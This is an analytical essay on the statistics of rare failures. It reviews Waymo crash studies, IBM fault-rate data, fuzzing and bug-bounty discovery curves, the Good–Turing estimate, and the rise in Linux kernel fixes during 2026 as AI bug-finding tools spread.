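Other drivers seem to have caused most of the serious crashes. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* reviewed Waymo's 45 most serious crashes over several months of 2025. The crash that was arguably most clearly Waymo's fault happened when a front wheel came off in Austin, a mechanical failure rather than a driving error. In October 2026, a speeding car in Atlanta hit an SUV and then a stationary Waymo, and two of the speeding car's passengers reported serious injuries (Waymo's account, reproduced in The Machine Record).

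Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was or might have been the main contributor to 10 of the 64 driverless crashes they considered serious enough to report to the police. Another vehicle hit the Waymo in 13 two-vehicle front-to-rear crashes, and the Waymo hit the other vehicle in two.

The crash record is therefore a poor guide to how many faults Waymo's software has. Ten crashes in 50 million miles are too few to estimate a fault-rate exponent, even if somebody sorted them by cause. The most severe crashes may reflect other people's driving more than the software. If so, fixing faults will reduce the severity tail only as far as it helps the car avoid other drivers' mistakes.

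Robotaxis also injure fewer people because they often drive empty, but this explains only part of the difference from human drivers. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 31 of the 64 cars were empty, and 81% of the crashes with empty cars caused no injury, compared with 55% of those with occupied cars. If all the cars had been occupied and injuries had been as common as in the occupied ones, there would have been about 29 crashes with an injury or an unknown outcome instead of 21. Human drivers would have had about 85 over the same distance. Waymo's airbags also deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes are down by as much as injury crashes.

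### The insurance institute's study

Critics have called for more evaluations from outside Waymo, according to Quartz (2026). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, published one by Teoh and colleagues in July 2026. Teoh and colleagues had to use Waymo's mileage figures, but they classified the crashes themselves.

Federal rules made robotaxi companies report even trivial contacts, so the researchers read the reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, plus those they were unsure about. This left 159 of the 736 crashes at all companies from 2021 to 2024. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of these in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

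| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

The Austin result means very little. Two crashes in 555,000 miles are compatible with any rate from 0.4 to 13 per million miles.

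Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the smaller gap in San Francisco may reflect inconsistent police reporting. Crash data for human drivers support this. Injuries occurred in 53% of police-recorded crashes in the San Francisco area but only 29% in Phoenix, as one would expect if San Francisco's records leave out more minor crashes. Arizona also has a lower damage threshold for reporting. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was about 76% below the human rate.

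The size of the reduction also depends heavily on the human benchmark and the area it covers. IIHS used the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo mostly drove in the city itself. Waymo's hub weights the human rate towards the streets the company's cars use and adjusts for unreported injuries. Its estimate for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the IIHS figure. Both sources show a reduction in San Francisco, but it is one of the smallest in the IIHS study and the largest for injury crashes on the hub.

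Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, objects to the small sample, the lack of motorway driving and the fact that the researchers kept only 22% of the reports. The last objection is the most serious, because deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective. But the researchers would have had to misjudge many crashes to account for the difference from human drivers. They counted 64 of the driverless Waymo cars' 372 crashes as reportable, and about 203 would have had to count to match the human rate. The lack of motorway driving limits where the result applies but doesn't bias it, since the researchers removed motorways from the human data too.

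Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because it includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating this standard does not make a car "safe". Comparing robotaxis with sober, attentive drivers would set a higher standard, but nobody records how many miles such people drive.

The study also has data on Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, which stopped driverless operations in October 2023. Cruise's driverless cars had 41 crashes that were or might have been reportable, and two of them caused serious injuries by the company's own classification. Waymo's 64 crashes also included two that caused serious injuries. These numbers are too small to show whether either company's crashes were more severe. The study doesn't include Cruise's mileage, so its crash rate is unknown.

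### A power law in how cars accelerate

In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) report a power law in ordinary driving rather than in crashes. They suspected that traffic simulators seldom produce realistic numbers of collisions because the simulated drivers are too predictable.

They used recordings of human drivers in Germany, China and the United States, and of automated cars in Europe and the United States. Waymo and Argoverse 2 supplied data from driverless-car projects, but most of the other "automated" cars were ordinary ones using adaptive cruise control or similar driver assistance. A neural network looked at the previous 2.4 seconds of driving and predicted a car's acceleration 0.2 seconds later, along with a standard deviation for the prediction. The quantity of interest, z, is the prediction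 error divided by that standard deviation. If δ is the chance of an error larger than |z| in either direction, their law is

|z| = c(δ^k − 1), or equivalently δ = (1 + |z|/c)^(1/k),

where c is positive and k is negative. The "shift" is the added 1, which makes δ equal 1 when z is 0. For large errors, δ falls as |z|^(1/k), so the tail exponent is −1/k.

The fitted curves follow the data closely, with an average R² of about 0.97. But the tail exponents range from 1.2 for Argoverse 2 to 67 for human drivers at one American intersection. With an exponent of 67 and the large c fitted there, the curve is nearly exponential over the range that matters. Calling the result a uniform power law is misleading because the formula can fit both heavy and light tails.

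Chen and colleagues then compared how well different distributions predict errors of more than five standard deviations. A Gaussian underestimated their frequency by a factor of about 71,000 on average. Two distributions with heavier tails did better: the Laplace was off by a factor of 12 to 27, and Student's t by a factor of 4 to 11. The shifted power law was nearly right. But the comparison favors the power law, because they fitted its c and k to each dataset and gave the other distributions fixed shapes. They also didn't try a lognormal. Their "log-likelihood" comparison doesn't show which distribution fits better, because the formula leaves out the data and gives the Gaussian the same score on every dataset.

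These large errors are also frequent. With the values fitted to Waymo's data (c = 4.1 and k = −0.23), 3% of errors exceed five standard deviations, or about one every six seconds of driving. A Gaussian would produce one every four days. Errors this frequent suggest that the neural network was overconfident in its predictions, not that the cars were constantly doing something dangerous.

The choice of error distribution made a large difference in simulated traffic. With Gaussian errors, simulated human drivers had no collisions in 35.3 million miles. With the shifted power law, they had 3.1 per million miles, while Chen and colleagues put the real rate at about 2. Simulated automated cars had 1.3 per million, compared with a reference range of 0.6 to 1.0. The study describes both results as statistically consistent with real crash rates, but its test statistics imply that the human figure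 comes from only about four collisions in 1.3 million miles, so the true simulated rate could be anywhere from 0.9 to 8 per million. The failure of the Gaussian simulation is much better established, and it is a reason for caution about replacing road testing with simulated miles.

The sizes of a car's errors don't show how failure rates vary across faults, because a single fault could produce all the largest errors. A large error may not even be a failure, since a car that brakes hard for a child has done the right thing. The exponent −1/k therefore can't replace the fault-rate exponent when calculating how much testing a car needs.

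## Software faults: IBM field data, random testing and bug bounties

Crash and disengagement records seldom show which failures share a fault, but IBM's records let Edward Adams trace customers' failure reports to the faults that caused them. His paper *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984) estimates how often each fault caused a failure, and it is still the classic measurement of its kind. Jones (2020) points out in *What do we know about software reliability?* that most fault data lack the number of users or any other measure of use, but IBM knew how much its customers used their machines because it charged them by use.

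### Failure rates at IBM, fault by fault

Adams studied nine of IBM's most widely used products and sorted their faults into eight classes, according to how long a single user would wait, on average, for a given fault to cause a failure. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, reprint his results, which average out as follows:

| Average wait for one user | Share of faults | Share of failures |
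|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

More than 60% of the faults were so rare that a single user would wait well over a thousand years to encounter a given one, and together they caused 2.9% of failures. The most common 1.4% of faults caused more than half of all failures. Faults were distributed very similarly across the nine products. The rarest class, for example, held between 31% and 34% of the faults in each.

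The table also gives a rough fault-rate exponent. Faults in each class are about 3.16 times (the square root of ten) as rare as those in the next more common class, so if a class holds k times as many faults as that neighbour, the exponent a between them is 2·log₁₀(k). The exponent is about 0.8 between the two most common classes, 0.6 between the 50-year and 158-year classes, and 0.15 between the two rarest. A single power law would give the same exponent throughout, while a lognormal gives one that falls steadily as faults get rarer. The fall here corresponds to a σ of about 3.3, slightly above the 2 or 3 that Bishop and Bloomfield consider typical of complex software.

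However, the fall at the rare end could be an artefact, because customers can't report faults they have never encountered. If the reports came from 5,000 years of combined use, customers would have missed 37% of the faults in the rarest class, and correcting for this would raise the last exponent from 0.15 to about 0.5. With 50,000 years of use, they would have missed almost none, so the exponent would barely change. The choice between a lognormal and a power law therefore depends on how much use the reports cover.

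### Which repairs are worth installing

Adams asked whether customers should install every available repair as a precaution or wait until they met the problem. He concluded that most of the benefit of preventive repairs comes from fixing a few common faults, which customers find early in a product's life. Once a product has had hundreds of months of use, the typical user is better off waiting to repair most newly found faults until they cause a problem.

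The reason is that repairs can add new faults. Someone who uses a product for five years has a 96% chance of encountering a fault from the most common class, but only a 0.1% chance of encountering one from the rarest. If both kinds of failure do equal damage, installing a repair for the rare fault makes sense only if the repair has less than a 0.1% chance of causing a new failure. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams found that most failures came from an attempt to fix an earlier one.

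For a vendor with 10,000 users, however, a fault that each user would meet once in 5,000 years will cause about two failures a year. The failure rate matters less if somebody is searching for faults to exploit, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for a rare input to turn up by chance.

Adams's table also implies that find-and-fix testing with perfect repairs would cut the failure rate tenfold after about 140 years of combined use and a hundredfold after about 2,400 years. The hundredfold cut thus takes 17 times as much total use as the tenfold cut. That ratio would be 10 if the exponent were constant at zero, and 100 if it were constant at 0.5. If customers had missed many of the rarest faults, the true ratio would be higher than 17.

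Cobb and Mills used the table to argue that testers should imitate real use instead of trying to cover every path through a program. They assumed that path-by-path testing is as likely to find a rare fault as a common one, while realistic testing finds faults in proportion to how often they cause failures. They calculated that each repair would then improve reliability 21 times as much with realistic testing as with path-by-path testing. The rounded shares in the table imply a factor closer to 30.

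A third of the faults IBM's customers reported from 1975 to 1980 were in the rarest class, but those faults caused less than 1% of failures. *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005) concludes from the first figure that testing can't find the causes of a third of all failures. That conclusion is about right, but for a different reason. Ladkin puts the practical limit of testing at faults that occur once in 100,000 hours, or 11.4 years. Testing IBM's products for that long and repairing every fault that appeared would have left 36% of the failure rate, mostly from faults in the middle of the table.

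### Defects that many customers rediscover

Software companies without IBM's usage data can still count how many customers report the same defect. Earlier researchers had described these counts with a geometric distribution, a lognormal distribution and a Pareto distribution, which is a power law. In *Metrics of Risk Associated with Defects Rediscovery*, Miranskyy, Davison and Reesor (2011) tried to fit all three to data from four versions of a large business program and found none adequate. In the second year after release, 87 defects in the first version were each rediscovered more than ten times, compared with 8 in the third version and 19 in the fourth.

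They settled on a more flexible curve made of two Kappa distributions, one for defects with few rediscoveries and one for defects with many. This curve scored best on the Akaike criterion for three of the four releases. But it has four parameters for each distribution plus the point where they meet, so it's no surprise that it fits better than a lognormal, which has two. The company had also scaled and rounded the counts to keep them confidential, and some customers ask for a repair as a precaution before they encounter the defect. For these reasons, the study is weak evidence against a simple curve.

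Rediscoveries also give little information about the rare faults that matter most for long tests. If all customers use a product in the same way, a defect's expected number of rediscoveries is proportional to its failure rate. The defects with dozens of rediscoveries are those that cause failures often, in the bottom rows of Adams's table. Nearly all the defects in the top rows would have no rediscoveries, whether they cause a failure once in 1,580 years or once in 5,000. A lognormal and a power law could therefore fit the rediscoveries equally well but imply very different amounts of testing.

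### Fuzzing and the cost of the next bug

Fuzzing is automated testing with random inputs. A program called a fuzzer might take a PDF file, change some of its bits at random, open the result in a PDF reader, and repeat this millions of times while recording every crash. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) report that Google had been running fuzzers on more than 25,000 machines since 2016 and had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser alone. Fuzzing is useful for studying rare faults because the number of trials is known exactly.

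Böhme and Falk analysed fuzzing runs totalling more than four years of computing time on almost 300 programs. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer found the same bugs in half the time. Finding more bugs in the same time required exponentially more machines, because each doubling of the machines added only about the same number of new bugs as the doubling before. The same pattern held for the amount of code the fuzzer reached.

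They illustrate this with an imaginary case in which Google finds nothing new in a month on 25,000 machines, then rents a hundred times as many and finds five more critical bugs, which it repairs. They say an attacker with twice Google's new number of machines would have at most about a 15% chance of finding another. That appears too low. If a hundredfold increase yields five bugs, the number found rises by 5/ln 100, or 1.09, each time the natural logarithm of the number of inputs rises by 1. The attacker's inputs are independent of Google's, so together they make a test three times as long as Google's. The attacker can therefore expect to find 1.09 × ln 3, or about 1.2, new bugs and has roughly a 70% chance of finding at least one.

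"Exponential cost" is one of the milder kinds of long tail, despite its name. Discoveries that grow with the logarithm of the number of inputs correspond to a fault-rate exponent of a = 0. With a = 0.5, the fuzzer would keep finding more bugs, but the failure rate from the remaining ones would fall much more slowly. Continuing to find many new bugs is therefore a worse sign for the program's reliability than finding hardly any.

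Böhme and Falk explain their results with a simulation in which bug rates follow what they call a power law. For each bug, they drew a number X uniformly at random between 0 and 32 and set the bug's chance of discovery to 2^(−X). This puts the same number of bugs into every twofold band of rates, so a is again 0.

The evidence for that exponent is limited. In their main experiments, Böhme and Falk simulated extra machines by dividing the recorded times by 2, 4, 8 and so on, which assumes the machines cooperate perfectly. Most of their curves cover less than a hundredfold range, over which a logarithm is hard to tell from a small power. The vulnerabilities came from a set of 25 programs, and the fuzzer stopped at the first crash in each. The curve therefore shows how the difficulty of finding a first bug varies between programs, and provides little evidence about the spread of rates within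 one program.

Several security researchers told Böhme and Falk that a better fuzzer would help more than extra machines. A fuzzer that follows the grammar of its inputs can reach code that random changes almost never reach, which makes formerly rare bugs common. Each bug's rate therefore depends on the fuzzer, and it differs from the rate ordinary users experience, since few people open files with randomly altered bits.

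### Other curves for discoveries

*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) models the number of vulnerabilities discovered each week as a power law, falling as t^(−α) after t weeks. It gives α as 2 to 4 for simple fuzzing and about 0.4 for bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report vulnerabilities. When α is above 1, discoveries eventually almost stop, so in this model the fuzzer is finding almost nothing new within months, while people keep finding vulnerabilities for years.

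The range for fuzzing appears to describe a different exponent. The experiments that Lohn and Jackson cite ranked each program's bugs from most to least frequent, and α was the exponent with which a bug's rate fell as its rank increased. If the i-th bug has a rate proportional to i^(−α), the number of bugs with rates above r grows as r^(−1/α), so a = 1/α. An α of 2 to 4 therefore means an a of 0.25 to 0.5. New discoveries per input then fall with an exponent of 1 − a, or 0.5 to 0.75, and fuzzers never stop finding new bugs. If this reading is right, the model's sharp contrast between human testers and fuzzers disappears. The experiments also didn't test the power law against a lognormal.

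A power law did poorly in another large set of random tests. In *The Search for the Laws of Automatic Random Testing*, Furia, Meyer and colleagues (2012) tested 42 classes (self-contained pieces of code) written in Eiffel, a programming language in which code includes explicit conditions it must satisfy. A violated condition reveals a fault, so the computer could count different faults automatically. A typical session ran about two million test cases. The researchers fitted nine formulas, including a power law, to the number of faults found as the number of tests grew. A cubic polynomial in the logarithm of the number of tests fit best for 62% of the classes and was among the best two for 90%.

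Such a curve eventually grows more slowly than any power, so it too implies a = 0. But over a limited range it can look like a power law. If the cubic term dominates, discoveries grow roughly as N^0.2 after two million tests. The formula also fits well partly because it has four adjustable parameters, and adding more terms always improved the fit.

Their tests of 38 Java classes gave a different result. The best formulas included A·N/(N + B), which levels off at a total of A faults. Testers would see exactly this curve if fault rates followed an exponential distribution, with no pile-up of faults near zero, and it corresponds to a = −1. But Java code lacks Eiffel's built-in conditions, so the researchers had to judge which failures were real faults. After they discarded the spurious ones, few were left to fit.

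### Bug bounties and the value of newcomers

The programmer Eric Raymond claimed that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that if enough people look, every bug will be easy for somebody. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, using data up to February 2016 from 35 public bounty programmes run through the company HackerOne. Most programmes had a burst of discoveries in their first weeks, followed by a long decline. Across all 35, weekly discoveries fell as t^(−0.4), with a standard error of about 0.04 in the exponent. Individual programmes varied a lot. Twitter's discoveries stayed almost constant, and those of the Russian social network VKontakte peaked months after the launch.

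Individual researchers soon met diminishing returns within a single programme. The chance of reaching a k-th bug fell as k^(−1.85) while the total reward rose only as k^1.40, so the expected payoff fell as k^(−0.45). Across all programmes together, the expected payoff rose slightly, as k^0.19. Researchers could therefore expect to earn more by switching programmes than by continuing to search the same one.

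The number of bugs found in a programme grew as the number of its researchers to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers found about 2.1 times as many bugs. Maillart and colleagues attribute this to the different skills and habits each person brings. One tester may often trigger a fault that another would almost never trigger, so a newcomer can find faults that more work by the same people would miss. Maillart and colleagues recommend that companies focus on recruiting new researchers rather than keeping those who have already done well.

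The recommendation is plausible, but comparing programmes can't prove it. Programmes with many easy bugs or generous rewards would attract more researchers, which would produce the same pattern even if newcomers had no special advantage. A company could test the effect by inviting new researchers to some randomly chosen products and asking its existing researchers to spend the same number of extra hours on others.

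### From published curves to the fault-rate exponent

The table below converts these results to the fault-rate exponent a. For random testing and bounties, the conversion assumes that each fault's chance of discovery per trial stays constant until somebody finds it.

| Evidence | Published pattern | Exponent a | Further assumption or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM products (Adams) | Shares of faults in eight rate classes | 0.8 for common faults, falling to 0.15 for rare ones | Customers had met nearly all the rarest faults |
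| Fuzzing cited by Lohn and Jackson | Rate falls as rank to the power −2 to −4 | 0.25 to 0.5 | No test against a lognormal |
| Fuzzing (Böhme and Falk) | Discoveries grow as the logarithm of inputs | 0 | Vulnerabilities from different programs pooled |
| Eiffel classes (Furia and colleagues) | Cubic in the logarithm of tests | 0, but resembling 0.2 | Flexible formula |
| Java classes (Furia and colleagues) | Discoveries level off | −1 | Few confirmed faults |
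| Bug bounties (Maillart and colleagues) | Weekly discoveries fall as t^(−0.4) | 0.6 | Constant effort every week |

The figure for bug bounties is the least reliable, because it depends on the number of trials per week and nobody recorded how long the researchers worked. If weekly discoveries fall as t^(−0.4), total discoveries grow as t^0.6. With constant effort, the number of trials is proportional to time, so a = 0.6. But if weekly effort falls as t^(−c), the number of trials grows only as t^(1−c), and

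a = 0.6 / (1 − c).

With c = 0.2, a is 0.75. With c = 0.4, a is 1, and the whole decline in discoveries would be due to people working less. If effort instead grew as t^0.2, a would be 0.5. These differences matter because cutting the residual failure rate tenfold takes about 320 times as much testing at a = 0.6 and 10,000 times as much at a = 0.75.

The effort spent looking for bugs wasn't constant. Maillart and colleagues found that in months when more new programmes opened, existing ones received fewer reports, about 1.2 fewer for each new programme in their simplest model. Companies also kept changing their software, which would have added new faults and slowed the decline in discoveries.

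### The Good–Turing estimate

Testers can avoid much of this uncertainty by counting how often each fault appears, as some of the earlier calculations for driverless cars did. Alan Turing devised the method during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If f₁ is the number of faults that have appeared exactly once in N trials, then

chance that the next trial reveals a new fault ≈ f₁ / N.

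As with driverless cars, this works because the expected number of faults seen exactly once is about N times the total rate of unseen faults, whatever the distribution of rates. If a trial can reveal several faults, the estimate gives the expected number of new faults per trial.

Suppose a fuzzer runs a million inputs and finds 60 different bugs, of which 30 appear once, 8 appear twice and the rest appear more often. The estimated chance that the next input reveals a new bug is f₁/N, or 30 in a million, where f₁ is the number of bugs that appeared once and N is the number of inputs. The standard error is about √(f₁ + 2f₂)/N, or 6.8 in a million, where f₂ is the number of bugs that appeared twice. The 95% interval runs from about 17 to 43 in a million.

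The estimate also sets an upper limit on how many new bugs to expect from a longer test. A second million inputs should reveal at most about 30, since the rate of discovery can only fall as testing continues. For a test a thousand times as long, the limit is 30,000, which is of little use because the true number might be far smaller. The same estimate fits a program with several dozen unseen bugs that each appear once in a million inputs and a program with 30,000 that each appear once in a billion. As with Koopman's two fleets, repairs would help the first program far more than the second.

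If every bug has appeared at least twice, f₁ and the estimate are both zero, but some risk may remain. By the same reasoning as for the zero-failure bound, the expected rate of unseen faults is at most about 3/N, or three in a million for a test of this length.

The estimate covers only the mix of inputs in the test, and it doesn't show how much harm an unseen fault would do. It also depends on how well testers recognise repeated faults. Fuzzing tools often group crashes by the sequence of functions running at the time. If a tool splits one bug that caused 20 crashes into 20 separate bugs, f₁ rises by 20 and the program looks much worse than it is. If it merges different bugs, the program looks safer than it is.

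Public bounty records are not enough for this calculation, because they list rewards but leave out duplicate reports of the same bug. Platforms could publish the number of bugs that only one person reported and some measure of the hours worked. Software companies with records like those of Miranskyy and colleagues could use the number of defects that only one customer has encountered, if they also know how much customers use the product.

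### Bugs per module

Researchers have also found power laws in how bugs are distributed across the parts of a program. *An Analysis of Bug Distribution in Object Oriented Systems* (Murgia, Concas and colleagues, 2009) counted the bugs in each source file of Eclipse and NetBeans, two large programs for writing software. Most files had very few bugs, but some had a great many, and the tail of the distribution followed a power law with a density exponent of 2.5 to 3.5. The number of files developers had to change for a single bug had an even heavier tail, with an exponent of 2.2 to 2.9.

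The "bugs" in this study include some requests for new features and some files changed only because a repair elsewhere required it. Zhang's earlier analysis of Eclipse, which counted bugs in larger units called packages, found that a Weibull distribution fitted better than a power law. Murgia and colleagues reply that the two distributions' tails are often impossible to tell apart.

Whichever curve is right, it describes where the faults are, not how often they cause failures. A file with 100 bugs may contain code that almost nobody runs, while the only bug in another file may crash the program every day. Suppose a program has 1,000 bugs that each cause a failure once in a million runs. Testers will need about 690,000 random runs to find half of them, whether the bugs are spread over 1,000 files or packed into ten. But if the testers can read the code, packing makes their work much easier,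 because a careful review of those ten files could find bugs that a million runs would miss.

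## The Linux kernel before and after AI bug-finding

The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, and its developers have kept a public record of every change to its code since 2005. Beale (2026) used this record in *Security Fix Dynamics* to measure how often people find faults in code of a given age. The rate for each age hardly changed from 2019 to 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, as AI bug-finding tools came into wide use, the rate roughly tripled for code more than six months old.

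### Linking each fix to the change it repairs

Kernel developers call each recorded change a commit. When they fix a bug, they normally add a "Fixes" tag naming the commit that introduced the bug. *Development statistics for 6.17* (Corbet, 2025) reports that version 6.17 fixed 245 bugs from the previous version and two that dated from 2005 or earlier.

Beale, who had Anthropic's Claude collect and analyse the data, followed these tags through a history of 1.5 million commits, of which 146,703 are fixes with a usable tag. Of those fixes, 18,726 address faults with a CVE, the public identifier for a security vulnerability. The kernel project now assigns a CVE to any fix with a plausible security consequence. When a fix names an earlier commit, it counts as one fix to that commit, and the commit's age is the time between the two. If the earlier commit was itself a fix, the later one is a follow-up.

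The data include only completed fixes with a tag, so they leave out reported bugs that are still unfixed. Nobody recorded how much effort went into searching for bugs.

### Discoveries that fall as one over age

The table shows follow-ups per year for every 1,000 earlier fixes. The second column shows the average of Beale's yearly rates, and the third shows what the rates would be if they were exactly 16/t, where t is the age in years.

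| Age of the earlier fix | 2019–2025 | If the rate were 16/t | May–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 days | 288 | – | 133 |
| 30–180 days | 70 | 70 | 72 |
| 180 days–1 year | 24 | 22 | 52 |
| 1–3 years | 9.6 | 8.8 | 31 |
| 3–5 years | 4.2 | 4.1 | 11 |
| 5–11 years | 2.2 | 2.1 | 6.9 |

After a fix's first month, the rate of follow-ups fell almost exactly in inverse proportion to the fix's age, so the total grew with the logarithm of time. A thousand fixes had about 24 follow-ups in their first month and about 11 more each time their age doubled. That rule gives 75 after two years, and Beale counted 76.

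This is the pattern to expect if the rates at which searchers find each fault are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. In that case a = 0, and the formula for find-and-fix testing gives a discovery rate proportional to 1/t.

Faults found between the ages of one and ten years mostly have detection rates between once a year and once in ten years. The next tenfold band, from once in ten years to once in 100 years, contains just as many faults, but finding them takes until they are 100 years old. For the kernel, each band would contain about 37 faults per 1,000 fixes.

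The fit doesn't prove that a is zero. If every fault were equally hard to find but people lost interest in code as it aged, the rate could fall in the same way. Developers also delete and rewrite old code, and Beale's rates don't account for that. If half of the code in a typical fix had disappeared by the age of seven, the rate for the surviving code would have fallen more slowly, and a would be about 0.2. Still, the simplest reading, that a is zero, agrees with Böhme and Falk's fuzzing experiments, in which discoveries also grew logarithmically.

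### What changed in 2026

Beale measures the change by dividing the number of fixes that code received in a period by the number expected from its age at the rates of 2018 to 2025. For code more than 180 days old, this multiplier was 1.2 in the last quarter of 2025, then 1.5, 2.5 and 3.9 in the first three quarters of 2026. The 95% interval for the last figure is 3.3 to 4.5. Earlier fixes and ordinary commits had similar multipliers, so the rise was not limited to code that had already needed repair.

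Part of the increase came from better record-keeping. The last multiplier falls from 3.9 to 3.4 when the baseline is only the year before October 2025. Developers had also become more likely to tag their fixes, and adjusting for this lowers the multiplier to about 3.0, with an interval of 2.5 to 3.4.

Fixes rose more for older code. Between April and September 2026, ordinary commits made one to four years earlier received 2.5 to 3 times the normal number of fixes, and those made five to ten years earlier received roughly 4 to 6 times the normal number. The median age of bugs with a CVE when fixed rose from a little over three years to 4.9 years.

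Fixes to old code also rose in the parts of the kernel that people had examined most closely. They rose 4.5-fold in core areas such as filesystems, memory management and networking, compared with 3.4-fold in drivers, the code that operates particular devices. The Linux news site Phoronix, quoted in Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026), said that most of the new vulnerabilities were low priority and many were in old or obscure drivers. Drivers did account for half of the fixes in Beale's data, but the share of fixes with a CVE rose from 22% to 38% overall and from 36% to 54% in the core areas, so the surge probably didn't consist mainly of trivial repairs. Neither source measures how many of these bugs an attacker could exploit.

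### Evidence that AI tools are responsible

In January 2026, the kernel project began asking contributors to declare AI assistance with an "Assisted-by" tag. Among fixes to code more than 180 days old, six declared AI assistance in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 2,457 (30%) in the third quarter of 2026. Excluding all the declared fixes would lower the corrected multiplier from 3.0 to about 2.1, so they explain only part of the rise.

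Undeclared AI use is probably common. Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel*, found 31 tagged commits among 14,251 and wrote that many contributors were clearly not adding tags when they should. When Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, proposed a simpler tag in July, a colleague noted that at least one maintainer was removing the tags from patches. The project dropped the tag in October because it had proved unreliable.

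People who handle the reports also attribute the increase to AI. In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced, Willy Tarreau said the kernel's security list was getting five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week about two years earlier, and that most were now correct. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, attributed the volume of fixes to reviews by AI tools, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo*. Beale calls the evidence strong but circumstantial, which seems fair for the kernel.

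### What the old curve measured

Commits from 2016 have not changed since, so if people suddenly find faults in them at several times the usual rate, those faults were there all along, apart from a few that later changes elsewhere made harmful. The slow decline in discoveries before 2026 therefore depended on the searchers' abilities as well as on the number of faults left.

Corbet had noticed the slowdown in September 2025. Three years earlier, a chart had suggested that every release from 5.0 onwards fixed more bugs than it introduced. By 2025, developers had found enough further bugs in those releases to move the starting point to 5.8, a shift of eight releases in the time that 16 new ones came out. Corbet therefore suggested that bugs were taking longer to find. A logarithmic curve would produce this slowdown, which is little evidence of how many bugs remain.

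Suppose the most elusive faults in the kernel are each detected at a rate of once in 100 years. A thousand ten-year-old fixes would then contain about 29 undiscovered faults. If the even spread of detection rates continued down to once in a million years, they would contain about 175. The discovery rates in the two cases would differ by only 10% at that age, which is probably too small a difference to detect reliably in Beale's data. The old curve was therefore no guide to what a better searcher would find, even though it was good for forecasting what the same searchers would find next.

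Beale suggests that the new tools help most with the faults that were hardest to find. In this model, a fault with an old detection rate h gets a new rate of A·h^β, where β is below 1. For an even spread of faults, the multiplier then grows with the code's age t as t^(1−β). Code from 2018–19 had a multiplier of 4.3 in mid-2026, compared with 2.8 for code from 2023–24, which implies that β is about 0.6. A uniform speed-up would also have produced a smaller gap, of about 14% by then, because searchers would use up the easier faults in young code sooner. Allowing for this raises β to about 0.75.

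If this model is right, the faults are still evenly spread on a logarithmic scale for the new searchers, and the exponent a is still zero, but the faults occupy fewer tenfold bands, with more in each. A tester could therefore have estimated a correctly before 2026 and still have badly underestimated how many faults the next generation of tools would find.

Duplicate reports support the same conclusion. Tarreau said that duplicates, in which people independently report the same bug, now arrived every day and had never happened before. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes kernel documentation according to which such bugs often surface "across multiple researchers, often on the same day". A bug that went unnoticed for years can evidently be easy to find with the right tool. The duplicates may only show that one family of tools is running out of faults it can find, although many duplicates would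 normally suggest that few faults remain.

As with fuzzing, these discovery rates differ from the failure rates users experience, because an AI tool may find a fault by reading code that users almost never run.

### Recording, newcomers and repair capacity

Better recording is unlikely to have produced the whole rise. Before the surge, LWN, a Linux news site, warned that more disciplined tagging would make fixes appear more frequent than they were. But Beale estimates that developers were already tagging 81% of fixes in the year to September 2025, so even perfect tagging could have raised the count by no more than 23%. Fixes that developers mark for inclusion in older, stable versions of the kernel can be counted without the Fixes tag, and they rose 3.4-fold. Tagging is a more serious concern when comparing old and new code. If developers used to tag fixes to very old code less often than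 other fixes, some of the larger rise in fixes to old code would be an artefact, and the data can't rule this out.

The number of contributors also grew. Version 6.17 had 2,038 developers, of whom 298 were new. *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that version 7.3 had 3,021, of whom 807 were new. First-time authors accounted for half of the increase in fixes to old code between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, but established authors also nearly doubled their output. From April–September 2025 to the same months of 2026, the number of people fixing old code rose by 76% and the number of fixes by 202%, so each person produced about 70% more on average. AI may also explain many of the newcomers, since it can help people who don't know the kernel well to find a bug and write a patch. Even if the extra discoveries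 came only from extra people, the old curve would still have been a poor guide to the number of faults left.

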